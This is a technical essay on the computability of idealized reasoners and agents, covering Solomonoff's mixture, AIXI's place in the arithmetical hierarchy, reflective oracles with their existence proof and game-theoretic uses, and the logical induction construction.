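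Another remedy is to make the agent explore more, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does. Its average performance approaches the optimum in every environment in the class, whichever machine it uses. However, it sometimes explores even when it expects the result to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also weak in any world where some mistakes are permanent, because the optimum is relative to the agent's current situation. An agent that falls into an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal from then on.

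### Learning part of a pattern

A sequence might have arbitrary odd bits, with each even bit repeating the bit before it. If no computable distribution generates the odd bits, the error bound does not apply, but we still expect a good predictor to learn the even bits. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) compares this to learning to label images of characters, where the labels may follow a simple rule even if no simple process generates the images.

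They prove that for some choices of the odd bits, M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1. This happens because M's probabilities for the next bit can sum to less than 1, which the following construction uses.

1. Pick a number n and start with the empty string z. Approximate M from below, and whenever this shows that M(zb) exceeds 2^(−n) for some bit b, add the *opposite* bit to z.
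2. Each addition rules out more than 2^(−n) of the probability, so the process must stop. At that point, M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most 2^(−n).
3. But a short program can generate z from n, so M(z) is at least about 2^(−K(n)), which shrinks no faster than a multiple of 1/n².
4. For large n, M therefore gives nearly all its probability to the possibility that the sequence ends after z.

Joining such strings for suitable increasing values of n gives a sequence on which M keeps making this mistake. If we then write every bit twice, M makes the same mistake on the even bits.

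Solomonoff had already proposed a normalized version of M, which assumes that another bit will always come:

M_norm(1|x) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized version, M_norm, learns every computable pattern, even one that determines only some of the bits in a sequence. Suppose a program that always halts either predicts the next bit or abstains. If it makes infinitely many predictions on a given sequence and all of them are correct, then M_norm's probability for the correct bit converges to 1 at the positions where the program makes a prediction.

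In the proof, we take the programs that predict a violation of the rule and cut off each one's output at its first violation, which turns it into a program for a finite string x. The probability of such programs is about 2^(−K(x)), which becomes negligible compared with M(x) as x grows along any infinite sequence.

The failure of plain M is therefore less serious than it appears. M and M_norm always agree on which bit is likelier, so someone who guesses that bit using either one will get every even bit right from some point on. Normalizing also doesn't make the forecasts harder to compute, since the normalized and unnormalized forecasts are both limit computable.

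It is still unknown whether M_norm learns partial patterns that give only probabilities, such as "every even bit repeats the previous one 90 percent of the time". Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a different predictor, which uses a reflective oracle, does learn such patterns.

### Worlds that contain the predictor

An environment that always outputs the bit to which M assigns the lower probability would make M wrong every time. The error bound implies that no such environment is computable.

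M is one of the semimeasures in the mixture, because a program can sample from it by running a universal machine on random bits. But M's forecasts are ratios, M(x1)/M(x), which a program can only approximate in the limit. So in general the mixture contains no correct hypothesis about a world where someone acts on M's forecasts. The same problem arises when two AIXI agents play a game, because each is part of the other's environment and neither is computable.

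It does not help to give the programs more power in the obvious way, by letting them all consult an oracle that gives fixed answers, for instance to every halting question. As Kusum explains, the best predictor for this larger class makes forecasts that even programs with the oracle cannot compute.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call what is missing a "grain of truth". Bayesian agents that learn about each other are guaranteed to converge on correct predictions if each assigns positive prior probability to the true world, including the other agents. Meulemans and colleagues also point out that AIXI treats its own policy as separate from the world, so it has no beliefs about itself as a program running in it. Their proposed successor predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and uses reflective oracles to ensure the grain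 of truth.

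## Classifying how uncomputable an idealized agent is

No program computes Solomonoff's mixture M or the actions of AIXI, but some functions are more uncomputable than others. Logicians compare them by how much outside help a program would need to compute them.

An oracle machine is a program that can, at any step, correctly look up whether a number belongs to a fixed set A. If A is the set of halting programs, the machine can decide whether any ordinary program halts, but not whether any program using the same oracle halts, because the proof that halting is undecidable applies to those programs too. The set of programs that halt when they have access to A is called the Turing jump of A, written A′, and it is always harder to decide than A. Repeating the jump gives an endless series of stronger oracles, beginning with the halting oracle.

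### Counting quantifiers

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions into the same levels by their logical form. We write a question as a check that a program can always finish, with quantifiers over the natural numbers in front. A Σₙ question has n alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "there is" (∃). A Πₙ question starts with "for all" (∀) instead, and a Δₙ question can be written in either form.

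| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | a finite check | Does p halt on x within t steps? |
| Σ₁ | ∃ | Does p halt on x? |
| Π₁ | ∀ | Does p run forever on x? |
| Δ₂ | both ∃∀ and ∀∃ | Is K(x) equal to n? |
| Σ₂ | ∃∀ | Does p halt on only finitely many inputs? |
| Π₂ | ∀∃ | Does p halt on every input? |
| Σ₃ | ∃∀∃ | Does p halt on all but finitely many inputs? |

Only alternations between "for all" and "there exists" count. Two neighboring quantifiers of the same kind count as one, because a single number can encode a pair of numbers. A bounded quantifier such as "for all y below 100" does not count, because a program can check every case.

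Emil Post proved that a machine with a halting oracle can decide exactly the Δ₂ questions and list the positive cases of exactly the Σ₂ questions. A machine with the second jump as its oracle can do the same for Δ₃ and Σ₃, and each further jump raises both levels by one.

### Computable in the limit

A function f is limit computable if some program, given any x, produces a sequence of guesses that converges to f(x). Equivalently, f is computable with a halting oracle. Suppose first that the values are whole numbers.

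- Given the guesses, a machine with the oracle can ask whether a search for a later, different guess would ever halt. When the answer is no, the current guess is f(x).
- Given a program that computes f with the oracle, we can imitate it without one. In round k, we run it for k steps and answer each halting question by running the program in question for k steps. The real computation asks only finitely many questions, so from some round on all our answers are right and the output stays at f(x).

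If the values are real numbers, the guesses may never reach f(x). In that case, the machine checks whether any later guesses differ by more than a chosen margin, and so computes f(x) to any accuracy we want.

Being approximable from below (or lower semicomputable) is a stronger property than being limit-computable, because the guesses must never decrease, so each one is a lower bound on the true value. The guesses for a limit-computable function may rise and fall, so at any particular time we have no guarantee about the true value. For example, our guess about whether K(x) equals n starts as no, changes to yes when we find an n-bit program for x, and changes back to no if we find a shorter one.

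### Solomonoff's mixture and its forecasts

To classify a numerical function f, we write out the condition f(x) > q for a rational number q and count the quantifiers. This gives only an upper bound, since a simpler formula might exist. We then look for a matching lower bound, either by diagonalization or by showing that we could use f to solve problems already known to be hard.

We can approximate M(x) by running all programs side by side and adding 2^(−program length) for each program that prints a string starting with x. Let m(x, k) be the total after k rounds. Then M(x) > q exactly when ∃k m(x, k) > q, so M is approximable from below.

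The lower bound follows from the earlier diagonal argument. If M were computable, its forecasts would be too, and there would be a computable sequence that M fails to learn. But M learns every computable sequence, so it is not computable.

The forecast M(x1)/M(x) is harder to approximate. Better lower bounds on the numerator raise the estimate, while better lower bounds on the denominator reduce it. If we arrange for m to keep strictly rising, then

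- the forecast is above q exactly when ∃k ∀ℓ m(x1, k) > q·m(x, ℓ)
- the forecast is below q exactly when ∃ℓ ∀k m(x1, k) < q·m(x, ℓ).

A machine with the halting oracle can search for both kinds of evidence and narrow the forecast down to any accuracy. The forecasts are therefore limit computable, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows. The paper writes the first condition with ∀ℓ ∃k, which can wrongly include a forecast exactly equal to q. This error doesn't affect the result here, but exact equality causes real difficulty for AIXI.

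Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that the forecasts are not approximable from below. Suppose they were.

1. Consider strings of ones of every length, and improve the lower bounds on M's forecast of another 1 until one of them passes 1/2. This must happen, because M learns to predict the endless sequence of ones.
2. At that point, write a 0 instead.
3. Continue with ones until a lower bound again passes 1/2, write another 0, and repeat forever.

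The resulting sequence is computable, yet M assigns probability greater than 1/2 to the wrong bit infinitely often, which contradicts M's convergence on computable sequences. The construction works only because a lower bound above 1/2 stays valid. If we had only guesses that converge, we would not know when to write the 0, because a guess above 1/2 could later drop below it.

M becomes harder to compute if we leave out the programs that print only finitely many bits, though this might seem like an improvement. "p prints forever" is a ∀∃ condition: for every n, there is a time by which p has printed n bits. Leike and Hutter show that on some universal machines the resulting mixture is not even limit computable.

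The proof uses the mixture to answer a Π₂ question, whether program n halts on every input. For each n, we give the machine a program of n + 2 bits that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then runs program n on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, printing another zero each time program n halts. This program prints forever exactly when program n halts on every input. The rest of the machine treats zeros and ones symmetrically. The mixture therefore gives the string 1…10 exactly 2^(−n−2) more weight than 0…01 if program n halts on every input, and gives the two strings equal weight otherwise. If the mixture were limit computable, we could answer the question in the limit, which is impossible because the question is Π₂ but not Δ₂.

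### AIXI

AIXI chooses the action with the highest value, so its level depends on how one defines value. One definition is the expected sum of discounted rewards the agent actually receives. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls this the recursive definition. If rewards are never negative, this value, like a forecast of M, is a ratio of two quantities that can be approximated from below, so it is limit computable.

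A machine with the halting oracle can estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. If it halves the permitted error at every step, its total loss stays below any ε we choose in advance. So there is a limit-computable agent within ε of optimal.

Exact AIXI also has to break ties. If two actions have the same value, better estimates of their values get closer together but never show whether the values are equal. Either action would do, but the agent must detect the tie before it can apply a fixed rule for choosing between them. The second jump is enough to decide whether two actions tie.

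Hutter's original definition of infinite-horizon AIXI, which Leike and Hutter call iterative, counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues with no further rewards, the agent takes the 0.01. This definition also places the agent one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, because approximations of value no longer rise steadily as one looks further ahead.

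| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, recursive value | second jump (Δ₃) | halting oracle (Δ₂) |
| AIXI, original value, finite lifetime | second jump (Δ₃) | halting oracle (Δ₂) |
| AIXI, original value, infinite horizon | third jump (Δ₄) | second jump (Δ₃) |
| An agent that knows its computable environment, which never ends | halting oracle (Δ₂) | no oracle (Δ₁) |

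The table gives upper bounds. Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. If it were, a program could run an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and reward 1 forever once it deviates. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from acting as it does. But this environment is one of AIXI's hypotheses and has predicted everything correctly, so the probability AIXI assigns it never falls below its initial weight w. The expected value of deviating would therefore always be at least w, and AIXI would eventually deviate from its own behavior, which is a contradiction.

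More can be proved about near-optimal agents, but only on specially chosen machines. These machines give a large weight to an environment that shows the agent a number n and offers two actions. The first gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The second gives a reward of 1 forever if program n halts, and otherwise ends the world. An agent within 1/9 of optimal must take the second action exactly when program n halts, so its choices can be used to solve the halting problem. On such a machine, a halting oracle is both necessary and sufficient to compute near-optimal AIXI with recursive value. With the original value and an infinite horizon, near-optimal AIXI can be as hard as any Π₂ question, and therefore not limit computable.

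The bounds for exact AIXI leave a gap. With recursive value, the second jump is enough, but the lower bound shows only that some versions are as hard as the halting problem. Leike and Hutter get a Π₂ lower bound by replacing AIXI's mixture with a specially built environment and fixing which action wins a tie. (Anyone comparing sources should note that V means the original value in *On the Computability of AIXI* and the recursive value in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.)

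The requirement that rewards be non-negative also matters. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to other utility functions, which requires interpreting the mixture's missing probability. If it is a chance of death, negative rewards can prevent the value from being approximable from below. If it is ignorance about what comes next, the agent can assume the worst continuation. The best achievable value is then approximable from below for any continuous, non-negative utility function that is itself approximable from below. Wyeth and Hutter note that this does not directly improve the result for near-optimal agents, which requires only that the value be limit-computable.

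### The prices of a logical inductor

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives an algorithm that computes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence on every day. The paper proves that the price of each sentence φ converges to a limit P∞(φ). Because the daily prices are computable and converge to these limits, the limits are limit computable.

The limiting prices, P∞, are not computable. If the inductor reasons about PA and PA is consistent, then P∞ is 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every refutable one.

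No program can compute P∞ to within 1/4. If one could, we could answer yes when its estimate is above 1/2 and no otherwise, which would give yes for every provable sentence and no for every refutable one. No procedure can do this because, as in Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's proof about proof length, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that PA proves if the procedure answers no and refutes if it answers yes.

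Computing a price to any desired accuracy does not tell us whether it is exactly 1 or very slightly less, so we cannot use a price of 1 to detect that a sentence is provable. The proof above needs only a rough estimate of the price, and it doesn't matter what the procedure outputs for sentences that PA leaves undecided.

The limiting prices are not approximable from below either. Since P∞(φ) = 1 − P∞(¬φ), lower bounds on the price of ¬φ give upper bounds on the price of φ, so if we could approximate every price from below, we could compute every price.

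### Approximation without a rate

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary program can approximate it and it cannot guide practical research. A limit-computable function has an "anytime algorithm", which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly require a computable method of refining beliefs. Their requirement excludes a 2013 proposal by Hutter and others for assigning probabilities to sentences, because Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that the proposal has no computable approximation.

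Limit computability gives no rate of convergence. If we could compute how long to wait for a guess of a given accuracy, we could wait that long and read off the answer, so the function would be computable. For a logical inductor, no computable function takes a sentence φ and an ε > 0 and returns a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε whenever φ is provable. If one did, we could decide whether φ is provable by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for an ε and a day after the one returned for that ε on which the price of φ is at most 1 − ε, which would show that φ is unprovable. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an unprovable sentence has a limiting price below 1, so one of the searches always succeeds.

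Sterkenburg makes this point against Solomonoff prediction. Anyone who uses the approximations must decide when to stop improving each forecast. If a program makes that decision, the resulting predictor is computable and therefore fails on some computable sequence. If no program can make the decision, the method is not usable. This is a good objection to treating limit computability as a weak kind of practicality, although someone building a predictor may be satisfied with one that fails only on sequences designed to make it fail.

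The classification also doesn't measure how much computation an agent needs. FairBotₖ's search through 20^k strings is computable, and so are a logical inductor's daily prices, though Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". An idea at a high level can still be useful. Leike and Hutter mention "impressive applications" that AIXI had inspired before they found a version with a limit-computable approximation.

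### Why a stronger oracle does not help

The hierarchy also explains why giving all of M's hypotheses an oracle A with fixed answers still doesn't let them use the best predictor's forecasts. The construction of M and the proofs of the lower bounds still work, because each program in them can also consult A. The new mixture is approximable from below with A, but its forecasts are only limit computable with A, so computing them takes the jump A′.

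As Kusum notes, giving the hypotheses A′ only moves the mismatch up a level. The class of hypotheses becomes larger, and its best predictor's forecasts require A″.

Reflective oracles avoid the mismatch by randomizing some of their answers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that some reflective oracles are limit computable, the same level of computability as Solomonoff's forecasts.

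## Using fixed-point theorems to build a reflective oracle

An oracle that answers questions about the programs consulting it seems impossible, because a program can ask what it will do and then do the opposite. Let M be a program that asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The recursion theorem lets M refer to its own code. If the oracle always answers yes, M always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, M always outputs 1, so the oracle is wrong either way.

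Suppose instead that the oracle answers yes with probability x, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. We can require the oracle to be right only when M's probability of outputting 1 is strictly above or below the threshold of 1/2. If x is 1/2, that probability is exactly 1/2, so either answer is acceptable and the contradiction disappears. No other x works, because if x were below 1/2, M would output 1 with probability above 1/2, and the oracle would have to answer yes every time. If x were above 1/2, it would have to answer no every time.

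Diagonal arguments rely on a rule that changes every answer, such as exchanging yes and no. The function x ↦ 1 − x has no fixed point on the two-element set {0, 1}, but it has one at 1/2 on the interval from 0 to 1. Randomizing helps only because M receives a sampled answer and not the probability x itself. If M could read x exactly, it could output 1 when x ≤ 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and no x would be acceptable. A program that draws a limited number of samples cannot do this, because its output probability is a polynomial in x and therefore continuous.

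### Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems

L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem of 1911 concerns a nonempty set K in n-dimensional space that is closed, bounded and convex. Closed means that K contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points, and convex means that it contains the whole line segment between any two of them. By the theorem, every continuous function f from K to itself has a fixed point, a point x with f(x) = x. (Logical induction uses this theorem to set prices.)

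In one dimension the proof is short. Let f be a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, and let g(x) = f(x) − x. Since f(0) ≥ 0 and f(1) ≤ 1, we have g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. By the intermediate value theorem, g(x) = 0 for some x, so f(x) = x.

Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem in 1941 to a map F that gives each point x of K a set F(x) of permitted values in K. If F meets two conditions, some x belongs to F(x):

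- Each F(x) is nonempty and convex.
- F has a closed graph: if xₙ converges to x, yₙ converges to y, and each yₙ is in F(xₙ), then y is in F(x).

Brouwer's theorem is the case where every F(x) contains a single point. Each hypothesis is necessary, as these examples without fixed points show.

| Theorem | Missing hypothesis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brouwer | f is continuous | on [0, 1], f(x) = 1 if x ≤ 1/2, and 0 otherwise |
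| Brouwer | K is closed | f(x) = x/2 for 0 < x ≤ 1 |
| Brouwer | K is bounded | f(x) = x + 1 on the whole real line |
| Brouwer | K is convex | f(x) = 1 − x on {0, 1} |
| Brouwer | f maps K to itself | f(x) = x + 1 on [0, 1] |
| Kakutani | F(x) is nonempty | on [0, 1], F(x) = {1} if x ≤ 1/4, {0} if x ≥ 3/4, and empty in between |
| Kakutani | F(x) is convex | on [0, 1], F(x) = {1} if x < 1/2, {0} if x > 1/2, and {0, 1} at 1/2 |
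| Kakutani | F has a closed graph | on [0, 1], F(x) = {1} if x ≤ 1/2, and {0} otherwise |

If we change F(1/2) to the whole interval [0, 1] in the example with the non-convex set, 1/2 becomes a fixed point. The new F describes the program M. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, F(x) contains the probabilities of yes that would be acceptable given what M does.

### What makes an oracle reflective

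Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider programs that can flip coins and call an oracle O. A query (M, p) consists of such a program and a rational number p between 0 and 1. O is reflective if, for every query,

- it always answers yes when M outputs 1 with probability greater than p
- it always answers no when M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p.

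In all other cases O may answer either way or randomize. Repeated calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query.

Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. O must answer yes when p is below 0.3 and no when p is above 0.5. Fallenstein and colleagues' construction also gives a single cutoff q between 0.3 and 0.5, with yes below it and no above it. A program can find q by binary search and use it as M's probability of outputting 1. This divides the 0.2 probability that M runs forever between the two outputs, which turns a semimeasure into a probability distribution.

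### The existence proof

The proof solves for the oracle's answers and the programs' behavior together. Let query(M, p) be a candidate for the probability that O answers yes to the query (M, p), and eval(M) a candidate for the probability that M outputs 1. An assignment gives each of these unknowns a value from 0 to 1. Because there are infinitely many unknowns, the proof needs Ky Fan's 1952 version of Kakutani's theorem, which covers infinitely many dimensions. The set K of all assignments is compact and convex, as the theorem requires.

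1. Count the contents of a program's memory as part of the program. After one step, M has then become another program N.
2. For any assignment, define the permitted revisions, query′ and eval′. The value of query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p, 0 if eval(M) < p, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
3. The value of eval′(M) depends on M's first step. If M simply becomes N, it is eval(N). If M flips a coin, it is the average of eval for the two programs M might become, weighted by their probabilities. If M calls the oracle, it is the same kind of average, with query supplying the probability of yes. If M halts, it is M's output, or any number from 0 to 1 if the output is neither 0 nor 1.
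4. Check the hypotheses. In a permitted revision, each unknown either has one required value or can take any value from 0 to 1, so the set of revisions is nonempty and convex. For the closed graph, consider a convergent sequence of assignments and revisions. The rules for eval′ use only sums and products, so they still hold in the limit. If eval(M) > p in the limit, then eval(M) > p from some point in the sequence on, so query′(M, p) is 1 from there on and in the limit. The case eval(M) < p is similar, and if they are equal, any value is permitted.
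5. By the theorem, some assignment is a permitted revision of itself. Let O answer yes with the probabilities that query gives.
6. By induction on T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then eval(M) > p, so O always answers yes. The other condition follows in the same way.

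For the program that contradicts its oracle, the rules require eval(M) = 1 − query(M, 1/2), and the only solution is 1/2 for both. A program that loops forever without calling the oracle only needs the same value at every step, so that value can be anything.

### Reflective oracles and Nash equilibrium

An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the utilities E computes by simulating the environment with each action. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The agent therefore always takes the action with higher expected utility, though the oracle may randomize if the two are equally good.

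The environment can contain other agents of the same kind. One example is matching pennies, a game in which modal agents have no equilibrium. Let g and h be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player wins if the choices match. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the first player's program E favors heads with probability h, and the second player's E favors heads with probability 1 − g. If h were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and h would be 0. If h were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make h equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so h is 1/2. Then g must also be 1/2, because otherwise the second player would not randomize.

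Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. The players are ordinary programs in the world, whereas game theory usually describes them separately from it. Each agent still holds the other players' actions fixed when comparing its own options, so it defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, even against an exact copy of itself.

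Nash equilibria can also provide part of an oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues consider n queries about programs that each call the oracle at most B times, and only on those n queries. They construct a game with n(2B + 1) players in which any equilibrium gives suitable answer probabilities. Three players are enough for the program that contradicts its oracle.

### The grain-of-truth problem

The agents above know each other's programs, but players often have to learn how the others behave. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if the players in an infinitely repeated game each do what is best given their beliefs, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, provided those beliefs contain a grain of truth. This means that each player assigns positive probability to the others' actual strategies. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies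 that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes a strategy with no set final round, which cooperates until the opponent defects. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the class. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property.

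The solution is the class of all strategies that programs can compute with one fixed reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy, and it contains best responses for two reasons. First, the oracle turns every program into a proper probability distribution, so a program with the oracle can list the class and predict with a mixture of its strategies. Second, the oracle can compare the values of two actions. Exact ties made AIXI harder to compute, but a program with the oracle doesn't have to detect them, because either answer is acceptable.

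Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and they supplied a full proof. The mixture needs care because Solomonoff's weights can only be approximated from below, and a forecast is one sum using these weights divided by another. Their program instead divides by the probability that its own oracle-completed version assigns to the history so far. Because the program can refer to its own code, it can get this probability from the oracle without simulating itself.

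Earlier impossibility theorems do not apply to this class. John Nachbar's theorem assumes that every randomized strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class that takes only actions the randomized one is reasonably likely to take, but the reflective class lacks some of these counterparts. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that learning fails in games such as matching pennies if we add small random real numbers to the payoffs. Exact ties then almost never occur, so rational players stop randomizing. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class excludes arbitrary real payoffs, and that the oracle's choices about non-halting programs can shift the players' beliefs enough to create an exact tie. This reply is consistent, but it means the players randomize only because the oracle balances their beliefs perfectly.

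If the players do not know the game either, doing what seems best may not lead them to a best response. In Leike and colleagues' example, one player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and could do better, but both players have dogmatic priors that make them expect disaster if they change. Thompson sampling avoids this by having each player pick a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, act optimally for it for a while, and then pick again. If everyone does this in a computable game, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response converges to 1.

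### Finding an oracle by backtracking search

Kakutani's theorem shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no method for finding one. Leike and colleagues describe a search that converges to one, and Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to programs with more than two possible outputs.

1. List all queries. At level k, a partial oracle gives each of the first k queries a probability of yes that is a multiple of 2^(−k).
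2. To test a partial oracle, run the programs in those queries for k steps, using the partial oracle to answer their calls. Leave a margin for rounding, and abandon a run if it makes a call that is not yet on the list. This gives lower bounds on the probabilities of outputting 0 and 1. Reject the partial oracle if the bounds already show that one of its answers is wrong.
3. If it passes, look for a partial oracle at level k + 1 that passes too and whose probabilities for the first k queries differ by at most 2^(−k−1). If there is none, go back and try another branch.

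The search never runs out of branches, because rounding the probabilities of a true reflective oracle gives partial oracles that pass every test. The proof therefore still relies on Kakutani's theorem to show that a reflective oracle exists. Each level has only finitely many options, so the search revises each level finitely often and converges to a limit. This limit is reflective because a longer run would expose any wrong answer, so the oracle is limit computable.

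It follows that no program can decide halting with every reflective oracle. Such a program would work with the limit-computable oracle O. A program able to decide halting could then compute, to within 1/3, the probability that O answers yes to a query about itself, and do the opposite. Its output would be deterministic, so O would have to give a definite answer, which would be wrong.

### The reflective universal inductor

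When a reflective oracle fills in the missing probability of a program that may not halt, the probability it assigns need not be related to simplicity. A mixture built with the oracle includes these arbitrary contributions. Meulemans and colleagues consider this a conceptual drawback, though they note that the mixture still converges to correct predictions in computable environments.

Their alternative, the reflective universal inductor, is a mixture ρ of programs that can consult an oracle about ρ itself. The oracle answers only questions of the form "After history h, does ρ give the next bit being b a probability greater than p?" Like a reflective oracle, it may randomize its answer when that probability equals p. Programs that stop producing output contribute nothing further to ρ, as in Solomonoff's original mixture.

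Meulemans and colleagues prove that such inductors exist, but only for programs that fix a limit on their oracle calls before producing each bit. An agent can therefore plan a fixed number of steps ahead but not over an infinite future. The agents must also all share one prior, whereas agents with a common reflective oracle can have different priors. I think reflective oracles are still better for studying how agents with different beliefs interact, and the new inductor is closer to a single trained model that predicts both itself and its surroundings.

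Agents in this framework also predict themselves, so an action can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical copies can therefore cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike the 2015 agents.

### Learning from incomplete models

Kusum uses a reflective oracle to study models that describe only part of a process. For each history, such a model gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the probability that the next bit is 1. If the model doesn't constrain that bit, the bounds are 0 and 1. For example, a weather model might constrain only the chance of rain after two wet days, to between 0.6 and 0.8.

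Let ξ be the best predictor in the reflective class, in the sense that it dominates every other member, and let dₜ be the distance from its forecast at step t to the model's interval. If l and u are computable and the true source respects them, then

E[Σ dₜ²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · (K(l, u) + C),

where K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program for the bounds and C is a constant that depends on ξ and the coding. The source itself can be as uncomputable as we like.

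The proof uses a predictor ν that copies ξ's forecast when it lies in the interval and otherwise forecasts the nearest endpoint. If the lower endpoint is 0.6 and ξ forecasts rain at 0.4, ν forecasts 0.6. Whenever the two differ, ν has the lower expected log-loss. But a program with the oracle can compute ξ's forecasts, so ν is in the class that ξ dominates, and ν's total advantage over ξ is bounded. The argument does not work for Solomonoff's M, because programs in its class cannot compute M's forecasts.

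Kusum also proves that ξ is calibrated on every sequence. Roughly, if ξ keeps making forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7, the proportion of ones at those steps ends up in or near that range.

### Which oracle to use

Suppose two drivers approach each other, and both do well if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle makes both keep left, another makes both keep right, and a third makes each choose at random. The convergence results assume that all players share an oracle. Drivers who used different oracles could crash even if each was certain of the other's choice.

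Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate players, but consider it sensible for an agent that predicts itself. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might also suit members of a common culture or parts of one mind. The assumption already includes much of what the theory was meant to explain, because the oracle determines in advance which convention the players will follow.

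Reflective oracles also differ in power. Any probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, is computable with some reflective oracle, because the oracle can store the necessary information in its answers about non-halting programs. So not all reflective oracles are limit computable. Every computable distribution is computable with every reflective oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any uncomputable distribution is too. Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether a given prior determines a unique reflective universal inductor.

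Requiring limit-computability does not determine a unique reflective oracle. The backtracking search finds one such oracle, but which one can depend on the order in which it tries the branches.

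## Following the logical induction construction

No program can compute a reflective oracle, so a real machine needs another way to assign probabilities to the results of calculations it has not finished. In *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson gives the extreme example of the probability that the digit of π at position 10^(10^1000) is a 3. Someone who knows no shortcut for calculating that digit should say about 1 in 10.

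Ordinary probability theory does not allow this answer. If A implies B, its rules make B at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 3. That follows from the definition of π, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues separate two reasons we might be unsure what a known program will output. We may not have seen its input, or we may not have had time to work out what the program does with it. The second is logical uncertainty, which we can reduce just by thinking.

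Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework assigns probabilities to all arithmetical sentences and gives every arithmetical truth probability 1. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) points out that an arithmetical formula for these probabilities would therefore define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The paper then weakens the framework by basing it on provability. Some of the resulting probabilities are definable in arithmetic, but none are computable. Logical induction's probabilities are computable every day because they have to be consistent with each other only in the limit.

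### The market and the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each sentence as a stock. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10 percent. The definition has these parts:

- A deductive process is a program that prints a growing list of theorems. On day n the list is Dₙ, which might contain every sentence with a PA proof of at most n characters.
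- A market is a program that gives every sentence a price from 0 to 1 each day.
- A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives, and makes everything in Dₙ true. A plausible world can still contradict PA in a way that the list has not yet exposed.
- A trader is a program that writes an order each day, in time polynomial in the number of the day. The order gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices so far, including that day's.
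- A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value its shares have there. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader of this kind exploits it. A shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), describes the lower limit on net worth as "finite risk tolerance".

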